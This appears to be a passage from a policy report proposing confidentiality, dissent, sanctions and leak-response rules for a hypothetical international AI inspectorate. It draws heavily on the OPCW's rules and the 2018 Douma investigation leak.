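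His other proposal concerns arguments over whether a state could cheat undetected. He wants experts to test possible ways of cheating under conditions agreed beforehand, disclose their funding, and have the tests repeated independently. For the sensitive tests, he calls for a panel whose members either have suitable clearances or are trusted by both sides. It would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they were. Daley warns that the panel would be useless if the parties did not trust it to guard their information or describe the results fairly.

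Neither the United States nor China accepts the other's security clearances, so the AI inspectorate would need a panel whose members both countries had approved by name. It should appoint the panel before any complaint arrives, because once one country is accused, each side will judge candidates by how they are likely to rule.

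## Supervising staff in service and responding to a breach

Having assessors work in pairs and locking up the evidence limit what an assessor can copy, but she may work at the inspectorate for years and will remember what she read after she leaves. The inspectorate therefore has to supervise her while she works there, hold her to some obligations after she leaves, and know how to respond if something leaks. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, has detailed rules for most of this and has had to use them in a bitter dispute over an investigation in Syria.

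### Rules for people with access

In its confidentiality policy, the OPCW (2017) sorts sensitive information into three grades.

| Grade | What disclosure could do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Harm the treaty, a state, a company or a person | Routine confidential letters, general reports on inspections |
| Protected | Cause substantial damage | Inspection plans, unpublished details of how a plant makes its products |
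| Highly Protected | Cause serious damage | Samples, photographs of a site, a company's customer list |

The state that supplies a document chooses its grade, and the OPCW cannot lower it without that state's written consent. An inspector who comes across ungraded sensitive information must treat it as Highly Protected until the state decides otherwise.

A document's grade determines how staff store and send it. Access depends instead on the need-to-know rule, so each job description lists the confidential information that the job requires. The OPCW must also give a state at least 30 days' notice before an employee gets access to information about that state.

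Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, every employee signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. The annex also forbids staff to disclose confidential information "even after termination of their functions" and sets no end date, so the duty is lifelong, like that of IAEA staff, even though the signed agreement need not be. A's informant may need protection for fifty years, so the AI inspectorate should write its agreements without an end date.

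The OPCW records who opens each confidential file, and when. Anyone copying a Highly Protected document normally needs a senior colleague's consent, and each copy gets a number. A separate oversight office audits the system.

A log can't show who photographed a screen or repeated something in conversation. The AI inspectorate could give each reader a copy with slightly different spacing, so that a leaked page would show whose copy it came from. This would not help if the leaker retyped the page.

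OPCW staff receive regular training, and when assessing performance, managers consider how well each person has protected secrets. Assessing this is sensible, but it gives someone who has mislaid a file a reason to keep quiet. The inspectorate should treat a mistake much more leniently if the person reports it within the hour.

### Contacts, renewed checks and departure

In an office with 22 nationalities, a rule like the American one on reporting foreign contacts would cover ordinary contact between colleagues, such as lunch. The inspectorate should instead ask staff to report particular events, such as a question about a case, an offer of a job or money, or a government's request for a private meeting. The Hungarian case shows that such reports achieve little if the security department dismisses them. A named person must therefore answer each report, and the inspectorate should not pass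 it to the assessor's home state, which may have made the approach.

There is little public evidence that continuous checks catch spies, and the inspectorate could not search national police databases anyway. It could ask staff to declare their finances, relatives and outside work each year, and repeat each background investigation every five years. At the rates assumed for the first round of vetting, this would take about 131 working days a year, which one investigator could manage.

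On an assessor's last day, the inspectorate should close her accounts, collect her equipment and go through with her what she still may not discuss. Staff should report any former colleague who asks about a case.

An assessor's next job is harder to control. If assessors serve for seven years, as OPCW inspectors do, eight or nine will leave each year. Paying each of them $130,000, the top of the estimated range for inspectors' salaries, to stay away from AI companies for a year would cost about $1.1 million annually. An assessor offered $3 million might give up the payment and take the job. Courts may not stop her either, because California, home to several leading developers, refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. The founding treaty could put the duty on companies instead, by requiring member states to stop a developer from hiring anyone who had inspected it in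 the past two years.

### The Douma leak

In April 2018 a suspected chemical attack reportedly killed more than 40 people in Douma, near Damascus. The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission, which reported in March 2019 that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible. In 2023 another OPCW team blamed the Syrian air force.

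In May 2019 a website run by critics of the investigation published an internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found in Douma. Its author thought someone had probably placed the cylinders by hand, whereas the mission's outside experts had concluded that the damage was consistent with a fall from the air. Defenders of the Syrian government took the document as proof that rebels had staged the attack, although its author had stated only probabilities.

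The OPCW opened an inquiry that July. Its deputy head led it with outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that two former inspectors had committed serious, "deliberate and premeditated" breaches. It names them only as Inspectors A and B. al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) identifies them as Ian Henderson, who wrote the assessment, and Brendan Whelan, who helped draft the mission's interim report.

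According to the inquiry, Henderson contacted engineering companies without permission in July 2018, and the mission's leader told him to stop approaching outsiders. He then engaged university professors and misled them into thinking the OPCW had officially hired them. More than a month later, he promised to share only public material and obtained written approval from a senior official who didn't know about the leader's instruction. But the USB drive he gave the professors held Highly Protected documents and images. He also exchanged drafts with them through his personal Gmail account and showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

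Whelan left the OPCW in August 2018. The inquiry found that he kept approaching staff to discuss Highly Protected information, including some who had no need to know it.

The investigators did not find enough evidence that either man had sent the assessment to the website. Henderson refused to say whom he had shown it to. At least ten people had seen it or a draft, including Henderson, two professors and the seven colleagues. Individually marked copies might have narrowed the search, but only if Henderson had used the OPCW's system to share the document.

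The OPCW responded by making confidentiality training compulsory for all staff and requiring them to confirm each year that they understood their duties. It also began to review its code of conduct and its rules, comparing the rules with those of six other international organisations. More training would probably not have stopped Henderson or Whelan. Each had worked there for more than ten years and had signed a secrecy agreement, and Henderson had received a direct instruction. None of the measures gave staff a new way to register a scientific disagreement.

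### What the two sides say

Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, said the two men were not whistleblowers but "individuals who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". The organisation mainly argues that they had incomplete information. Henderson had only a minor supporting role, and both men had stopped working on the case before the mission did most of its analysis.

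Berlin Group 21's *Additional Background Information Regarding the OPCW FFM Investigation*, written by supporters of the two men, disputes this. It says the mission had conducted 87 per cent of its interviews and analysed 70 per cent of its samples by June 2018, while Whelan was still there. It accuses managers of secretly changing the interim report, excluding most of the people who had worked in Syria, and ignoring repeated requests for an internal inquiry or a meeting with the Director-General. It adds that auditors had criticised the OPCW for having no whistleblower policy.

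Both accounts of the timing may be largely right, because a count of interviews and samples leaves out the outside experts' later study of the cylinders. Henderson disagreed with that study.

The leaked drafts give some support to each side. al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents*, by a writer who rejects the claim that the attack was staged, compares them with the published reports. In June 2018 a team member had complained about three phrases in the managers' draft, including one that called the cylinders the "likely" source of the chemical. The final report changed all three in the direction the team member wanted. Most of the material that managers had cut from the interim report also reappeared in the final one, but a passage on how gas might have spread through a building did not. So managers did not ignore every objection. But when a colleague accused the team leader of overruling the team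 on another point, the leader replied that most members supported him and that he could "take unilateral decisions". Henderson claimed in a memo to Arias that about 20 inspectors were concerned.

The inquiry could not settle who was right about Douma. Syria's government asked why the OPCW had not addressed the contents of the leaked documents. The reply, in the Syrian Mission to the OPCW's *Note Verbal* (2020), was that the inquiry had to establish whether staff had broken the rules, not assess the information.

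Whelan challenged his punishment at the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears disputes between the OPCW and its staff. According to al-bab, the tribunal ruled in late 2025 that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had wanted. Almassian adds in *Whistleblower Vindicated* that it set aside his censure and his ban from future OPCW jobs because nobody had properly informed him of the charges. Whelan (2026) wrote that the ruling "isn't an absolute win". The tribunal did not consider whether the attack was staged, though some of his supporters treated the ruling as proof that it was.

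### Recording dissent without publishing the evidence

If all the evidence is secret, a scientist who thinks her employer is about to publish a false finding can only keep quiet or break the rules. The AI inspectorate should give her a way to object within the rules. It would need this more than the OPCW does, because a wrong finding about B's model could lead to sanctions within weeks.

Any assessor who worked on a case, including one who had since left the team, could file a signed dissent. The inspectorate would classify it at the same level as the evidence and keep it in the same locked file. Those who wrote the finding would have two days to answer in writing, and the dissent and the answer would go to the three reviewers who took no part in the test. The published finding would state how many people dissented and on which question, for example that one of four attack specialists doubted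 the model had acted without human help. The reviewers would check that this wording was fair and revealed nothing dangerous.

A dissenting assessor might also need outside expertise, as Henderson did. The Fact-Finding Mission shared confidential material with its own three engineering experts, but with official approval and controls. The assessor should be able to ask the reviewers to approve an expert on the same terms, and get written reasons if they refuse. Managers should not be able to use her dissent against her when her contract comes up for renewal.

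This procedure has drawbacks. B would quote any dissent that helped it, and an agent working for B could file a false one with little risk. The reviewers would have to judge the dissent's argument without knowing the motive behind it, as they would with an honest colleague's. The procedure also wouldn't satisfy anyone who believed the reviewers were part of a cover-up. We can't say whether it would have prevented the Douma leak, because nobody has established who leaked the assessment or why.

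### What immunity protects

International officials generally have immunity from prosecution and lawsuits for what they say, write and do as part of their work. Without this immunity, B could arrest an assessor for a finding it disliked. Inspectors may have wider protection. NACWC, India's national authority for the chemical weapons treaty, notes that OPCW inspectors have the same privileges and immunities as diplomats.

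Immunity exists for the organisation's benefit, so the official can't insist on keeping it. At the OPCW, the Director-General can waive it, but only if an individual is clearly responsible for a serious breach that has caused damage. The official may be able to appeal. Former staff can still have immunity for what they did in service, so the Director-General may need to waive theirs too.

Spying is not part of a UN official's job, which helps explain why an American court could try Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev in 1978. A leak is less clear-cut, because an assessor who sent a file to an outside expert could claim that she was doing her job, as Henderson might have argued.

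A waiver only allows a prosecution, and a state still has to bring one. Under the OPCW policy, states are to take appropriate legal action "to the extent possible", but each decides whether its laws apply. An assessor's home state may have no suitable law, because secrecy laws often protect only the state's own secrets. A trial might also require prosecutors to show the court the evidence the inspectorate was trying to protect. And if the home state received the secrets, it would be prosecuting its own source. Many states, including China, do not extradite their citizens, so no other state could try an assessor who had gone home.

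The AI inspectorate's founding treaty could require every member to make disclosing the inspectorate's secrets a crime, and allow the other members to prosecute if the home state did not. This would at least make travel risky for a disloyal assessor.

### The sanctions that remain

The OPCW can discipline serving staff under its staff rules. If someone has already left, it can issue a written censure, ban the person from future jobs there, or take away money such as entitlements from the staff savings fund. It could also consider using the signed secrecy agreement in a lawsuit.

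Punishments have to be proportionate. In one case summarised by the United Nations, an official gave confidential information to a close colleague outside the organisation. The UN's tribunal agreed that this was misconduct but ruled that ending his employment was excessive and a written censure would have been enough.

Financial penalties might deter a careless or indiscreet assessor but would be unlikely to deter a spy. If the AI inspectorate held back a tenth of a $130,000 salary for seven years, an assessor would have $91,000 to lose. That is a tiny fraction of the reward the United States has offered for information on Iran's nuclear programme.

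A state harmed by a breach can't sue the OPCW, because the treaty says the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. The state can take the dispute to the Confidentiality Commission. Member states nominate the Commission's 20 members, four from each of five regions, who serve in a personal capacity. The Commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations, though two states in dispute with each other can agree beforehand to accept its decision. The Commission held its 27th annual meeting in October 2025, according to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025).

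An equivalent commission would give A and B an alternative to taking a complaint to the press. But it could not make a stolen training method secret again, and a company whose weights had leaked would want more compensation than a small inspectorate could ever afford.

### The first week after a leak

Suppose that on day 12 of the power-grid case, somebody posts part of one of A's attack programs on a public forum. The inspectorate's four attack specialists have read it. Anyone can now try to use the code, and B's police may be able to work out who gave it to A.

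1. Within an hour, the duty officer blocks the four specialists' access to the file and tells them that this is not an accusation. Two people copy the access logs and seal them.
2. Within three hours, the inspectorate warns those in danger. A hears first, so that it can try to get its informant out of B. Power companies and the makers of the affected software get enough detail to protect themselves, and the forum gets a request to remove the post.
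3. By the end of day one, the director has told all the members what leaked and appointed outside investigators who are not nationals of A or B. As at the OPCW, the investigators sign secrecy agreements, use encrypted laptops and leave the evidence with the organisation.
4. On day two, the investigators compare the post with each specialist's marked copy. They also ask A and B to check their own files, because the leak could have come from A's government or from the company whose model wrote the program.
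5. On day three, anyone whom specific evidence implicates receives the charges in writing, with time to reply. The inspectorate suspends that person on full pay and restores the others' access.
6. From day four to day six, the three reviewers work out which parts of the case depended on the suspect.
7. On day seven, the director tells the members whether the investigation can continue and how long it needs. He does not name the suspect.

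If only one of the four specialists leaked the code, blocking all of them means treating three innocent people as suspects. It also nearly stops the case, because refusals had left the inspectorate with only five attack specialists who could work on it. The 30-day clock should therefore pause, but for no more than a week. Without that limit, an agent working for B could delay a finding indefinitely by leaking a page at a time.

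The inspectorate should decide quickly who may see the file, since a week may be long enough to limit the damage. It should take much longer to decide whom to punish, because a week is far too short to judge guilt. The OPCW's inquiry took about seven months, and the tribunal overturned Whelan's punishment more than five years later.

### Whether the finding survives

If the investigators proved that one of the four specialists was disloyal, and she had helped to write the finding against B, the members would need a reason to believe it that did not depend on her. Her leak would not show that the finding was wrong, just as the reports of American spies among UNSCOM's inspectors did not show that Iraq had disarmed.

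The reviewers should first set aside anything she handled alone. If the inspectorate kept to its two-person rule, there should be little of it. The fingerprint of the model's weights would still be valid, because other people checked it while engineers from A and B watched.

Her judgement is harder to remove. Suppose the specialists had voted three to one that the model could disable a grid without human help, and she was one of the three. Without her vote, the count is two to one, and she may have persuaded the other two. The reviewers should read the test record and reach their own view before they see how anyone voted.

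Whom she worked for also matters. If she was A's agent, she had a motive to find against B, and B will say so. If she was B's agent, a finding against B looks stronger, since her colleagues reached it despite her efforts to prevent it. But she might have voted with the majority to protect her cover, so the reviewers can infer little from her vote either way.

If she designed the mock grid, rereading the record will not be enough. The inspectorate would need to run a new test on B's server, and B might refuse to allow one. If B refuses, the inspectorate should withdraw that part of the finding and publish what the remaining evidence supports, even if that is only that B has the model A complained about.

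A disloyal assessor may also be discovered long after the case. Germany identified Rainer Rupp 16 years after he joined NATO. The inspectorate should therefore keep a sealed record of each test for at least 20 years, under the same five-key lock as the evidence. The inspectorate would have to store some dangerous material for longer than it would like, but without the record nobody could check what the assessor had done.
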